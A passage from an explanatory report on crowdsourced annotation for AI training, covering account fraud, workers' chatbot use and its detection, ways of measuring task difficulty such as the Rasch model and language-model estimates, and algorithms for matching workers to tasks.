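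The majority vote gets all 20 wrong. From those guesses, the method estimates that Finn and Gus are perfect and that Eve is right only 80% of the time. It then re-estimates the answers using these accuracies and treats the wrong answers as certain. Repeating the steps changes nothing. If mistakes were independent, Finn and Gus would be very unlikely to make the same 20, so the method attributes the disagreements to errors by Eve. Hiring more people who learned the old guideline would make things worse. A few gold items on the revised doses would reveal the problem, as long as whoever wrote the key had read the revision.

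A platform can learn even less from agreement when workers are judging preferences, because careful people can want different things. Suppose that in every comparison 60% of the public prefers one reply and 40% the other. A careful worker and a careful expert will agree only 52% of the time. A worker who tosses a coin will agree with the expert 50% of the time, so the platform can hardly tell the careful worker from the coin-tosser by comparing their answers with the expert's.

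*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) calculates how many answers an expert would have to check to judge how carefully one worker works. On three of four real preference datasets, the number was between 100 and 500, even under very favourable assumptions. The fourth needed far fewer because most of its comparisons had a clear winner. If a worker makes 1,000 comparisons a week, an expert doing a weekly check would have to redo a few hundred of them. Liu and colleagues point out that a company that can afford this could hire the experts to do the work instead.

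One proposal is to show workers some of the same items twice. Someone choosing between two options at random will repeat their choice about half the time, while a careful person nearly always will, however unusual their tastes. This needs no expert or answer key, but it measures reliability, not validity. A worker who always picks the longer reply would get a perfect score, and so would one who consistently follows a misreading of the instructions.

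### Borrowed and purchased profiles

A profile can accurately describe the account holder while someone else does the work. For AlgorithmWatch's *Scams and Shadow Workers*, a reporter joined a messaging group whose organiser claimed to hold verified Outlier accounts in the US, Canada and the Philippines that were "ready to task". The reporter posed as a man in Spain called Bartolome, and was soon contacted by "Felix", who had a Kenyan phone number and wanted someone in Spain to open an Outlier account for him to use.

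Business Insider found at least 100 Facebook groups selling access to real or fake AI-training accounts, according to Briefly's *AI training is booming*. Meta removed about 40 groups and pieces of content after the reporters alerted it, but sellers still advertise on Facebook, WhatsApp and Telegram. Some of the buyers may be good at the work but live in a country where they can't get it. The platform can't tell, because the CV and test results belong to someone else.

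According to AlgorithmWatch, platforms usually defend themselves by linking each account to a local phone number and address, an identity document and a tax number. In the deal that Felix wanted, a real resident of Spain would pass all these checks honestly and then hand over the account. To catch that, a platform has to keep checking who is working. Katya, the former journalist, had to accept a background check and install monitoring software on her computer before she could start at Mercor, according to 凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese account of her story.

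Such checks raise privacy concerns. On October 27, 2026, the campaign group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under European data-protection law, partly over biometric identity checks on Outlier (Hetzscholdt, 2026, *On 27 October 2026 privacy group noyb filed five GDPR complaints*). Regulators have not yet ruled on them.

One person may also run several accounts. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a short survey about drones on Mechanical Turk and Prolific in summer 2025. They found closely related internet addresses among 41% of participants on Mechanical Turk and none on Prolific. Related addresses don't prove fraud, but if one person does control three accounts that give the same answers, the Dawid-Skene method will treat them as three workers who agree and rate them all highly.

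### Answers from a chatbot

OpenAI has thousands of contractors who help improve its models. Cox (2026) reports in *People Training OpenAI’s AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* that some of them have lost their jobs for using AI to do this work.

Researchers noticed the problem early. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues' *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023) estimated that between a third and a half of Mechanical Turk workers used a language model on a task that involved summarising text. Newer measurements are all over the place:

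- Xu and Malkin flagged 84% of their participants on Mechanical Turk and 8% on Prolific. Everyone on both sites had an approval rate above 98%.
- Asher, Gold and colleagues (2026), in *Chatbots Are Undermining Crowdsourced Research in the Behavioral Sciences*, recorded the keystrokes of 928 people on Prolific between May and July 2025. About 9% submitted text that they couldn't have typed themselves.
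- Sehgal and colleagues found help from ChatGPT in only 1% of 712,930 Prolific submissions between December 2022 and February 2026, with no upward trend.

The last figure covers every kind of study, including quick ones where using a chatbot would take more effort than it saved. The other two come from studies in which people had to write. Sehgal and colleagues could also detect only ChatGPT use, although three-quarters of their participants regularly used another AI service too. They found that AI help was more likely in longer and better-paid studies. Work for AI companies is often long, well paid and full of writing, so 1% is probably too low an estimate for it.

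A requester who wants correct facts may not mind if workers used AI to find them, but one who wants human opinions will mind AI help. Of the submissions that Sehgal and colleagues flagged, 55% contained AI help with something personal or subjective, such as an attitude or a preference.

The worst finding for skill profiles is that cheating raises scores. In Asher and colleagues' study, suspected cheats outperformed everyone else by up to 1.5 standard deviations. With a gap that large, the typical cheat would beat about 93% of honest participants and rank near the top of a qualification test. In Xu and Malkin's study, however, only 67% of suspected AI users passed a simple reading check, compared with 91% of the others. The suspected users may have used a chatbot for the written answers and clicked through the rest. If so, they would score misleadingly well on a test of written answers, but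 perhaps not on a multiple-choice test.

Chatbots also make agreement between workers a less reliable measure of skill. Xu and Malkin scored how similar the written answers were in meaning, with identical texts scoring 1. Answers suspected of being AI-written averaged 0.54 with each other, compared with 0.35 for the rest. If most workers paste an item into the same chatbot, they will share its mistakes, just as Finn and Gus shared the old guideline.

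### Catching it

The simplest countermeasure is to ask people not to use AI. When Xu and Malkin did this on Prolific, they flagged none of 50 participants, compared with four of 50 when they didn't ask. That difference is small enough to be chance. Asking may also make the work worse. In *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (2023), workers asked not to use AI wrote summaries with fewer of the important keywords.

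A stricter method is to block copy and paste, which Xu and Malkin tried on Mechanical Turk. At least 27% of participants still seemed to use AI. Another 14% sent back no keystroke data, which suggests that they had tampered with the page, and 29% gave useless answers, such as "traffic jam" in reply to a question about data policy. Preventing people from pasting in a chatbot's work didn't necessarily make them do better work themselves.

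Many requesters fall back on judgement. Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues (2026), in *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?*, surveyed 155 researchers, of whom 100 had collected written answers from online workers. Forty-four of those had noticed AI use. The two most common giveaways they named were an AI-like style and suspiciously quick completion. Yet Xu and Malkin's suspected AI users were, if anything, slower, with a median of about ten minutes against six for everyone else. (Nine of the 155 researchers admitted to using AI to fill in the survey about AI use.)

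Software can look for AI-written text, but Prolific's detector covers only open-ended questions. About half of the assisted submissions that Sehgal and colleagues found involved ratings, choices or other short fixed answers. Workers who produce preference data only choose the better of two replies, so a worker who asks a chatbot which is better and clicks on that one leaves no text to analyse.

AI agents, programs that can complete a task without a human, are a newer worry. Phelim Bradley, Prolific's chief executive, says in an open letter that the company's checks for agents, launched in February 2026, were 100% accurate in internal testing. A company's test of its own product is weak evidence, though.

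When few participants are AI agents, even tests with a low false-alarm rate can flag more humans than agents. Agents make up no more than 1% of participants on most platforms, according to Sehgal and colleagues. Two of those researchers work for Prolific, as Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* points out. The tests in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms* wrongly flagged 2.4% of people tested in person. If 1% of 10,000 participants were agents, tests with that error rate would catch at most 100 agents and wrongly flag about 238 humans. The same study found that between 6% and 41% of participants failed, depending on which of seven platforms they used. If the 2.4% error rate also holds online, false alarms alone can't explain those failures, so they are hard to reconcile with the 1% estimate. The number of agents may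 also rise quickly, since cheap, freely available ones now make such fraud more worthwhile, as *Cheap, open agents make LLM pollution harder to mitigate* (2026) warns.

Human workers who use chatbots may be easier to deal with, because a few of them submit most of the chatbot-assisted work. Of the 408 workers whom Sehgal and colleagues followed, 68% had used ChatGPT on at least one submission, but 21 workers accounted for 64% of the assisted submissions. Removing those 21 would have cut the share of submissions that were assisted from 1% to 0.4%. A single requester may see such a worker only once, but the platform has everything the worker submits. It could therefore combine weak signals from hundreds of tasks, and could tolerate far more errors about individual answers than a single requester could.

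## How can anyone measure how hard a task is and what skills it needs?

To match workers to tasks, a platform needs to know how hard each task is and which skills it requires. Anyone can estimate this before the work begins, but checking the estimate requires comparing it with the difficulty shown by workers' mistakes. Most of the good checks come from exams, because hundreds of people answer the same questions and the results are kept.

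### Asking people

For *Modeling Task Complexity in Crowdsourcing* (2016), Yang, Redi and colleagues asked workers to rate 61 real tasks. The researchers copied the tasks from Mechanical Turk, posted them on another platform and had about 15 people do each one. Workers then filled in the NASA Task Load Index, a questionnaire with six scales: mental demand, physical demand, time pressure, effort, frustration and how well they felt they had done. They also chose which scales mattered most, and the researchers used those choices to calculate a weighted average from 0 to 100. The researchers threw out careless questionnaires, which left 710.

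Yang and colleagues concluded that workers perceive complexity coherently, but the ratings appear quite noisy. The tasks' average scores had a mean of about 64 and a standard deviation of about 11.5 points. According to the formula the researchers fitted, workers' scores for one typical task had a standard deviation of about 25 points, so a single rating depends more on who gives it than on the task. Averaging a dozen ratings still leaves about 7 points of noise.

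These scores also measure how much effort a task takes rather than how likely workers are to make mistakes. Typing out a long recording, for example, can be exhausting even if it isn't easy to get wrong. The researchers didn't compare the scores with workers' accuracy.

Experts in a subject may not be good at predicting which questions other people will get wrong. In *NLP Methods May Actually Be Better Than Professors at Estimating Question Difficulty*, Zotos, de Jong and colleagues (2025) gave three professors of machine learning 112 true-or-false questions from past exams, with the answers marked, and asked them to estimate what percentage of students had got each one right. The rank correlations between the professors' estimates and the students' results ranged from -0.01 to 0.24, where 1 means a professor put the questions in the right order of difficulty and 0 means the order was unrelated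 to the results.

Guessing the average percentage every time would have produced smaller errors than any of the professors made. That comparison is a little unfair, because the professors had seen only one real result, had to guess the average too, and had never taught these courses. But they agreed with each other moderately well, so they seem to have shared a mostly wrong idea of what the students would find hard.

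Professional test designers have similar trouble. According to *Synthetic Student Responses* (2026), experts' ratings of difficulty are inconsistent, and their questions often perform differently than expected once real students answer them.

### Length, steps and time

A program can quickly count a task's words, links and images. Yang and colleagues used such features to predict the workers' average scores, and their best method missed by 9.18 points. Guessing the mean every time would do roughly as well, missing by about 9.2 points, if scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 11.5. Features that reflect the requester's view of the task, such as the pay, the time limit and the entry conditions, did no better, with an error of 9.94 points.

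Length is also a poor predictor of how hard exam questions are. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) predicted the difficulty of questions from two American licensing exams, the USMLE for physicians and the PANCE for physician assistants. They used simple features, mainly the length of the question and its options, the number of options and whether there was an image. The rank correlations between predicted and actual difficulty were 0.23 on the USMLE and 0.10 on the PANCE. Medical exam writers follow rules against padding and needlessly complicated wording, so length is less informative than it might otherwise be. It may be a better predictor for crowd tasks, which often have no editor.

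One PANCE question describes a woman who wants a copper IUD and asks which condition in her medical history rules it out. The answer is Wilson disease, in which the body can't get rid of copper properly. The question is short and takes only one step, so it would seem easy if difficulty were measured by counting words or steps, but it was among the harder ones on the exam. Someone who has never learned that Wilson disease rules out a copper IUD will struggle to work it out, and the other conditions listed look like more familiar warning signs.

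The example comes from a second study by the same researchers, *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?* (Xiong, Walker and Jiang, 2026). They gave Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 hundreds of questions and their real difficulty, and asked it to describe what set the hard ones apart. Its descriptions gave little weight to length, images or the number of options, and more to misleading clues and options that were all defensible.

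Steps seem to make arithmetic harder, at least for AI systems. Cui, Debelak and colleagues (2026), in *What Makes Something Hard(er)?*, found that language models did worse on school maths problems in which each calculation depended on the one before.

Completion time, which platforms already record, can be a misleading measure of difficulty because a worker who misunderstands a question may answer it quickly. In Yang and colleagues' study, workers found tasks that involved creating content about 12 points more demanding than tasks of interpretation and analysis, yet completion times didn't differ significantly between types of task. The researchers describe an earlier method that measures time and errors together. The requester runs a pilot with different time limits to estimate how long workers need to reach a certain accuracy. This is more informative than time alone, but the pilot has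 to be run first.

### Error rates and the Rasch model

The most direct way to measure difficulty is to have people answer an item and count their mistakes. *Can LLMs Estimate Student Struggles?* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that more than 300 medical students answered each of its USMLE questions. With 300 answers, the measured error rate has a margin of error of at most about 6 percentage points. A requester who collects three answers per item can observe only four error rates: 0%, 33%, 67% and 100%.

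A raw error rate also depends on who answered. If only strong workers choose an item and 80% of them get it right, it may well be harder than an item that 70% of weak workers get right. The Rasch model, which dates from 1960, deals with this by giving each worker an ability and each item a difficulty:

P(correct) = 1/(1 + exp(-(ability - difficulty)))

A worker with an ability of 1 has a 73% chance of getting an item right if its difficulty is 0, a 50% chance if it is 1 and a 27% chance if it is 2. Software fits the model by searching for the abilities and difficulties that make the recorded right and wrong answers most likely.

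The chance of a right answer depends only on the gap between ability and difficulty. If we add 5 to every ability and every difficulty, the worker's ability rises from 1 to 6 and the easiest item's difficulty rises from 0 to 5, but the chance of a right answer is still 73%. Adding any other constant also leaves the chance unchanged, because the constant cancels when we subtract difficulty from ability. Data therefore can't show where zero should be, so researchers set it by convention, such as by giving the average worker an ability of 0.

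An item's difficulty is defined only relative to a pool of workers. Suppose a typical medical student has a 27% chance of answering a certain question correctly. A platform that sets that student's ability at 0 would record the question's difficulty as 1. If a typical physician has an ability of 2 on the same scale, the physician's chance is 73%. A platform that employs only physicians, and sets the typical physician's ability at 0, would record the same question's difficulty as -1. The two platforms would need some workers or items in common to compare their scores.

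The Rasch model also gives each worker a single ability score. If Ana and Ben, the specialists in medicine and sarcasm, both answer every item, the model will estimate that they are equally able and that the two kinds of item are equally difficult. It will then predict 75% accuracy, their average, for each of them on every item, so its predictions can't be used to decide who should get which items. A platform could fit a separate scale for each skill, but it would first have to know which skill each item needs.

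A mistake in the answer key can also make a problem look hard. Cui and colleagues fitted the Rasch model to 5,000 language models' answers to 1,319 school maths problems. In about 1% of the problems they tested, the reference answer contained an error or contradiction. These problems came out 3.7 units harder than the rest, compared with 1.5 units for problems with several linked calculations. An extra 3.7 units would cut a solver's chance of answering correctly from 90% to 18%. The size of this effect is uncertain because at most 13 problems had faulty answers, but a test's hardest items are a good place to look for mistakes in the key.

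### Asking a language model

A requester learns an item's error rate only after paying for answers, but a language model can estimate the item's difficulty before anyone has seen it. Li and colleagues gave more than 20 models four sets of exam questions with the correct answers, and compared the models' difficulty ratings with students' results. The average rank correlation was 0.28. It was highest for the maths section of the SAT, an American college admission test, at 0.41, and lowest for the USMLE, the American medical licensing exam, at 0.13.

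More capable models weren't always better at judging difficulty. GPT-5 averaged 0.34, below the older GPT-4.1's 0.44. The models' ratings agreed more with each other than with the students, and the advanced models tended to underestimate how hard the questions were. *Can LLMs Really Understand Item Difficulty Levels?* (2026) found the same tendency in GPT-5.4 on a reading and writing test.

Some newer models are better at ranking questions by difficulty. In the studies by Xiong and colleagues, Claude Opus 5 reached 0.44 on the USMLE and 0.49 on the PANCE. But the difficulty scores can still be misleading. When asked to place each question on a percentile scale from 0 to 100, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol never went above 68 on the USMLE or 58 on the PANCE. A platform that used those scores to reserve the hardest quarter of questions, those above 75, for specialists would send them none. With a rubric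 for judging difficulty, most of the models used more of the scale, but all five commercial models ranked the questions slightly less well.

Models can estimate difficulty better by comparing questions than by rating them directly. Xiong and colleagues showed six openly available models pairs of questions and asked which would be harder for examinees. Each model judged every pair in both orders, and each question appeared in at least 40 pairs. The researchers turned the results into scores with the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that one question is judged harder than another depends on the gap between their scores. The Rasch model has the same form. The best judge, Google's Gemma 4, agreed with the real order in about 64% of pairs, and in more than 80% when the true gap was largest. On the USMLE, its rank correlation was 0.42 with comparisons and 0.35 with direct ratings. Ten to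 15 comparisons per question would have given about 95% of the full benefit.

The table below compares these results. Its last column estimates how often an item that scores in the harder half really belongs there, assuming that scores and difficulty both follow a bell curve. Guessing would be right 50% of the time.

| Score | Test | Rank correlation with real difficulty | Chance of being in the harder half |
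| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple features, such as length | PANCE | 0.10 | 53% |
| Simple features, such as length | USMLE | 0.23 | 58% |
| Best result from a professor | Machine learning | 0.24 | 58% |
| Average language model in Li and colleagues' study | Four tests | 0.28 | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5 | USMLE | 0.44 | 65% |
| Claude Opus 5 | PANCE | 0.49 | 67% |

The difficulty of questions may be easier to predict in other subjects than in medicine. Xiong and colleagues cite a study of 5,170 maths and reading questions for young children. Experts listed features that might make a question hard, and a language model rated each question on those features. Predictions based on the ratings correlated with real difficulty at up to 0.87.

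Researchers can also have language models answer the questions and see which ones are hard for them. *Take Out Your Calculators* (2026) estimates difficulty by having models play the part of students. Strong models can be poor at this because questions that are hard for people are often easy for them. Li and colleagues found that this changed little when they told the models to act as weak students. Zotos and colleagues trained a program mainly on nine language models' uncertainty about each exam question. It reached 0.85 on one of their two exams, but they tested it on only about a dozen questions.

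All of these are exam questions with an answer key, so a platform that wants to score contract reviews or rubric writing would have to repeat the checks on its own tasks.

### Tags, trees and lists of abilities

To identify who would find a task easy, the platform needs a record of the skills involved, not just a difficulty score. The simplest kind of record is a tag, such as "Java" or "medicine". Tags are quick to write, but a program that looks for exact matches won't offer a task tagged "Java" to someone whose profile lists only "Java threads", a more specialised skill.

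Mavridis, Gross-Amblard and Miklós (2016), in *Using Hierarchical Skills for Optimized Task Assignment in Knowledge-Intensive Crowdsourcing*, arrange skills in a tree instead. In their example, programming is one level below the root, core Java is below programming, and Java threads is below core Java. English reading is on a separate branch. The distance between two skills depends on the most specific skill in the tree that covers both:

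distance = (levels in the tree - level of the shared skill) / levels in the tree

This tree has three levels, with the root as level 0. Suppose a task needs Java threads:

- A worker who knows core Java shares a skill at level 2 with the task, so the distance is (3 - 2)/3 = 1/3.
- A worker who knows only programming in general shares a skill at level 1, so the distance is 2/3.
- A worker who can only read English shares nothing but the root, so the distance is 1.

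A worker whose skill is more specialised than the task requires counts as a perfect match, with a distance of 0. The program then looks for the set of assignments with the smallest total distance.

These distances depend on the layout of the tree, not on anyone's performance. Extending the gardening branch to four levels would raise the core Java worker's distance from 1/3 to 1/2, even though the worker's skills hadn't changed. Workers would stay in the same order, but a rule such as "no one further than 0.4" would now exclude this one. The method also assumes that each task needs a single skill, that the requester has labelled it correctly and that the workers' profiles are right.

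Many tasks need more than one skill. In *Optimal Complex Task Assignment in Service Crowdsourcing*, Tang gives the example of translating a book about Java. The requester sets the share of each skill, and a test scored with the Rasch model provides each worker's starting level. If the shares are 60% translation and 40% Java, someone who scores 1 on translation and 0 on Java gets the same rating, 0.6, as someone who scores 0.6 on both, leaving aside the small bonus that Tang's formula gives for related skills. But the first person may not be able to follow the book.

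A third approach is to list general human abilities. In *A Capability Requirements Approach for Predicting Worker Performance in Crowdsourcing*, ul Hassan and Curry started from a psychologist's list of 52 abilities and adapted eight for short online tasks: comprehension, bilingualism, writing, comparison, judgement, perception, identification and reasoning. For each of 11 common kinds of task, they then marked which of these abilities it needs. Such a list can be used to find workers for a kind of task they have never done. For example, someone good at tagging images may also be good at comparing them.

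But the eight abilities include no subject knowledge. Fact-checking has the same entry whether the facts concern film stars or drug doses, so a platform would also need a skill tree. The researchers chose the abilities by reading task descriptions. They also asked workers which abilities three of the tasks required, but only 17 completed all three.

### Fourteen tasks under one label

All these methods begin with someone deciding what counts as one task. Wu (2026), in *Exploring and Testing Skill-Based Behavioral Profile Annotation*, shows that a single task can contain many smaller ones. The task was to describe how Chinese writers use colour words metaphorically, as in *hēichē*, literally "black car", which means an unlicensed taxi. For each example, an annotator made 14 separate judgements, such as the word's class, the kind of words around it and whether its tone was positive or negative.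 Wu treats each judgement as a separate skill.

Two people annotated the same 300 examples, following the same written rules. Each then went back alone to the answers on which they had disagreed. Wu measured their agreement with kappa, which is 0 if two people agree no more than chance would predict and 1 if they always agree. The results for three of the skills were:

| Skill | Kappa in the first round | Disagreements | Resolved in the second round |
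| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Word class | 0.89 | 9 | 7 |
| Type of word to the left | 0.11 | 237 | 163 |
| Type of grammatical construction | 0.04 | 239 | 0 |

The last two skills looked equally unworkable after the first round, but a second look settled 69% of the disagreements about the word to the left and none of those about the construction. According to Wu, making 14 judgements at once had overloaded the annotators, which a second look could fix, while the rules about constructions were too vague to follow. Of the 14 skills, Wu classed five as workable from the start, four as recoverable on a second look and five as underspecified.

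The overload explanation is plausible, but there were only two annotators. They may also have changed some answers because they could tell which ones were in dispute. A better test would ask people who hadn't seen the examples to consider one skill at a time.

If a platform gave the whole job one complexity score, that score would be too high for word class and would hide the broken rules about constructions. A language model might help find such differences. GPT-5.4 tended to do worse on the skills where the two people disagreed more, with a correlation of 0.88, but across individual examples the correlation was only 0.02. So the model could help a requester decide which of the 14 judgements needed attention, but not which sentences.

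*Autoscoring Anticlimax* (2026) found a similar mismatch in the marking of schoolchildren's short answers. Items that human markers disagreed on weren't necessarily hard for language models, and models did poorly on some items that people marked consistently.

### Three reasons why workers disagree

Requesters often have no answer key, so they use disagreement between workers as a sign of difficulty. Suppose 100 workers split 60 to 40 on each of three questions. One asks whether a drug dose is within the official guideline. Another asks whether a chatbot's reply is "complete", without explaining what that means. The last asks whether a street in a photograph looks safe to walk down at night. A score based only on disagreement would rate all three as equally difficult, but requesters could use further evidence to tell them apart.

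| | Drug dose | "Complete" reply | Safe street |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Likely cause of the split | Hard item | Unclear instructions | No single answer |
| Do workers who do well on similar items agree? | Mostly | Often not | Often not |
| Does rewriting the instructions reduce the split? | A little | A lot | A little |
| What else would help to identify the cause? | Workers change their answers when they see the guideline | Workers give different definitions of "complete" | Workers with different backgrounds give different answers |

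None of these tests is conclusive. The best workers may agree because they all learned the same outdated guideline. If the answer key is wrong, they may agree with each other but not with the key. And a question can be both hard and badly worded.

Unclear instructions are a common problem. Nouri, Gadiraju and colleagues cite research in which inexperienced requesters wrote unclear or incomplete descriptions and got poor work back. Gadiraju, Yang and Bozzon write in *Clarity is a Worthwhile Quality* that workers often attempt such tasks anyway because they need the income. But better wording helps only if people read it. Rothwell, Carter and colleagues found in *Job Complexity and User Attention in Crowdsourcing Microtasks* (2016) that most workers in their experiments didn't read the instructions, even very brief ones.

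Exams have ambiguous questions too, and error rates can hide them. Zotos and colleagues left out five questions that the examiner had judged ambiguous and marked correct whether students answered "true" or "false". Every student who answered them would have got them right, so by error rate they would have been the easiest questions on the exam.

When people judge whether a street is safe, their disagreement may be the most useful thing the requester can learn. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026) reviews 346 papers on how people produce data for AI. It cites evidence that men's judgements of street safety miss risks that women experience. It also criticises the common practice of treating such differences as errors and removing them, usually by majority vote or a statistical model.

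A platform that scores all three questions as complex may send them all to more expensive workers. That makes sense for the drug dose. For the chatbot's reply, the requester would be paying a physician to guess what "complete" means. If several physicians happened to guess the same way, the requester would see no disagreement and might never find out that the instructions were unclear. A more expensive worker's opinion of the street is no more correct than anyone else's, and it is weaker evidence of how safe the public would feel there.

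## When should matching beat screening or collecting more answers?

Matching is worth paying for when different workers do best on different items and the platform can identify who does best on which. Screening is better when the same few workers do best on everything and have time to do it all. Collecting more answers doesn't require skill profiles, but it only works on items that most workers would get right.

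### Getting the most correct answers

Let p be the chance that a particular worker gets a particular item right. The requester decides who does what, and wants to maximise

expected correct answers = the sum of p over all assigned pairs of worker and item

Assignments are limited by the number of answers each item needs, the time each worker has, and the budget for pay. If every answer costs the same and the platform knows every p, a computer can find the best assignment quickly. This is much harder when the requester combines several answers to one item, because the value of each answer then depends on the others.

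Workers' available time matters most when some workers are better than others at everything. For example, if Cara is right 90% of the time on every kind of item and Dev 60%, splitting 100 items equally between them gives 75 correct answers on average. If Cara has time for only 70 items, the best assignment gives her those 70 and Dev the other 30, for 81 correct answers. If she has time for all 100, the best assignment gives her every item, for 90 correct answers. The best assignment is therefore the same as screening when the same workers are best on every item and have time to do them all.

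Prices can change which approach is best. If Cara charges $2 an item and Dev $1, a budget of $150 for 100 items covers 50 items from each, and the total falls back to 75. Buying more answers from people like Dev is still a poor substitute for Cara, because three of them would cost $3 an item and their majority vote would be right only 65% of the time.

The algorithms in *Online Assignment of Heterogeneous Tasks in Crowdsourcing Markets* (Assadi, Hsu and Jabbari, 2020) try to maximise the number of tasks completed on a fixed budget, rather than accuracy. Workers name the tasks they can do and the pay they want. Maximising completed tasks makes sense if everyone who claims a task does it well, but workers' claims about their own skills are weak evidence that they will.

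### When workers arrive one at a time

Workers usually log in to a platform one at a time, and the program has to assign each of them a task before it knows who will come next. Ho and Vaughan (2012), in *Online Task Assignment in Crowdsourcing Markets*, designed an algorithm for this situation that also estimates what each worker is good at.

A "greedy" program, which gives each arriving worker the items they do best, can waste experts. Suppose an expert is right 95% of the time on easy items and 90% on hard ones, while a novice is right 90% of the time on easy items and 50% on hard ones. There are equal numbers of easy and hard items, and the expert arrives first. The program gives the expert the easy items and the novice the hard ones, so average accuracy is 72.5%. Swapping the assignments would raise it to 90%.

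Ho and Vaughan set a deduction for each task, which reflects how much other workers could achieve with it. The program subtracts the deduction from the worker's expected accuracy and assigns the task with the highest resulting score. In this example, a deduction of 20 points on easy items is enough. The expert scores 75 on easy items and 90 on hard ones, so the program assigns the expert the hard ones. The novice scores 70 on easy items and 50 on hard ones, and gets the easy ones.

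The program has to estimate both the prices and the skills:

1. For the first tenth or so of arrivals, spread each worker across the tasks and score the results.
2. Use each worker's average score on a task as an estimate of their skill at it.
3. Calculate the prices that would have made the best use of those workers, given how many answers each task needs.
4. From then on, give each arriving worker the task with the highest skill minus price.

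To test it, Ho and Vaughan paid 612 workers on Mechanical Turk to sort pictures of ellipses into two groups. They created different "skills" by showing workers different examples at the start, so that some looked for differences in length, others in colour and others in angle. Everyone did all eight versions of the task in each job they took, so the researchers could replay the data under different assignment rules, giving each program only the results of the tasks it had assigned.

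Their algorithm beat both random and greedy assignment. Its lead over the greedy programs was larger when some tasks were harder than others, because those programs used up the easy tasks early and then had to give hard ones to people who couldn't do them. When the tasks differed only in the skills they required, as with Ana and Ben, greedy assignment did nearly as well. It may therefore be enough for a platform where the supply of each kind of specialist roughly matches the amount of work for them.

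Ho and Vaughan also proved that if the program uses a share g of all arrivals for exploration, and its skill estimates are off by no more than e on average, it will achieve at least (1 - g)(1 - 2e) of what it could achieve if it had everyone's true skills. With g and e both at 10%, that is 72%. This is a weak guarantee. The best possible accuracy for Ana and Ben is 90%, and 72% of that is about 65%, which is worse than the 75% they would get from random assignment. The replay is better evidence that the method helps.

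The guarantee also assumes that workers arrive in random order, that they return often and that the requester can quickly check the quality of their work. In the experiment, 268 of the 612 workers did only one set of tasks, despite bonuses for doing more. If no worker ever returned, the program would have no data on them and its assignments would be no better than random. Quick checking is realistic for sorting ellipses, but much less so for a rubric that a lawyer took two hours to write.

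### Should the best worker get the hardest item?

In the example with the expert and the novice, the expert should take the hard items. But a general rule of sending the items with the highest complexity scores to the workers with the best profiles can reduce accuracy.

Suppose two workers, with abilities of 2 and 0 in the Rasch model, have two items to share. The table shows each worker's chance of getting each item right, with the harder item first.

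| Difficulty of the items | Abler worker takes the harder item | Abler worker takes the easier item |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 and 0 | 27% and 50% (mean 38%) | 5% and 88% (mean 46%) |
| 1 and -2 | 73% and 88% (mean 81%) | 27% and 98% (mean 63%) |

In the first row, the harder item is too hard for both workers. Giving it to the more skilled worker raises the chance of a right answer by only 22 points, from 5% to 27%, and lowers the chance on the easier item by 38 points. In the second row, the easier item is so easy that the more skilled worker's extra skill makes little difference on it.

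The best way to split two items between two workers depends on how much more likely the abler worker is to answer each item correctly. In the Rasch model, this lead is largest when an item's difficulty is halfway between the two workers' abilities, and it shrinks equally as difficulty rises or falls from there. The abler worker should therefore get the item closer to that midpoint. Here the midpoint is 1, so the abler worker should take the item of difficulty 0 over the one of difficulty 3, and the item of difficulty 1 over the one of difficulty -2.

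This assumes that both items matter equally. If a mistake on the harder item would do more than about 1.7 times as much harm as a mistake on the easier one, as it might if the harder item were about a drug dose, the more able worker should take it even in the first row. But a 27% chance of getting a drug dose right is too low, and reassigning these two workers wouldn't fix that, so the requester needs to find a third.

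### Predicting how well someone will do an unfamiliar task

Platforms often lack a record of each worker on each task, which we have assumed they have so far. Slivkins and Vaughan (2013) point out in *Online Decision Making in Crowdsourcing Markets* that if a worker could be arbitrarily good or bad at every task, there would be no way to generalise from one task to another. Any prediction therefore has to assume that skills have some structure.

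Jung and Lease (2013), in *Crowdsourced Task Routing via Matrix Factorization*, adapted a method used to recommend films. It starts with a table that has a row for each worker, a column for each task and the worker's accuracy in each cell, though many cells are empty. Jung and Lease assumed that a few hidden abilities explain the whole table. Their program gives each worker a score on each ability and each task a weight on each ability. It adjusts these numbers until multiplying each score by the matching weight and adding the results reproduces the known accuracies as closely as possible. The same calculation then fills in the empty cells.

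Suppose the program finds two abilities, on which Ana scores 0.9 and 0.6 and Ben scores 0.6 and 0.9. Neither has checked drug labels before, but other workers have, and their results give that task weights of 0.8 and 0.2. The prediction for Ana is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.6, or 84%. For Ben it is 66%. The program can calculate the weights without being told that the first ability has something to do with medicine, but only if some workers have already done the task.

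Jung and Lease tried this on three commercial text-processing tasks from Mechanical Turk. They looked at the 54 workers who had completed everything and compared ways of picking the best ten for each task:

| Way of picking ten workers | Their average accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| At random | 69% |
| Highest average on the other tasks | 79% |
| Matrix factorisation | 93% |

The second row is close to screening on overall skill, so on these figures screening gained 10 points and the more elaborate method another 14. That is a large gain, but it comes from replaying old data in which workers had chosen their own tasks. People might turn down tasks that a program assigns, or do them less well. The ten best workers would also have to do all the work. And the most accurate workers tended to be accurate on every task, so part of the gain may come from identifying people like Cara more reliably, which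 would be better screening rather than better matching.

The method also needs related tasks and a lot of data. In simulations, it did no better than simple averages when the tasks had little in common or when only a tenth of the table was filled in. For the real tasks, Jung and Lease left out anyone who had done fewer than ten items, which excluded more than half of the workers on each task. A platform would have no such prediction for those workers.

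Even for the 54 workers with complete records, the predictions typically missed by about 21 percentage points. If those errors were independent and followed a bell curve, a program relying on the predictions would rank two workers who differ by 30 points, as Ana and Ben do on medical items, in the wrong order about 16% of the time.

### One specialist or three votes?

How much do such mistakes cost? Imagine a large pool with equal numbers of people like Ana and people like Ben, the specialists in medicine and sarcasm. Accuracy ranges from 60%, if the profiles always name the wrong kind of specialist, to 90%, if they always name the right one:

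accuracy = 60% + 30% × the chance that the profile is right

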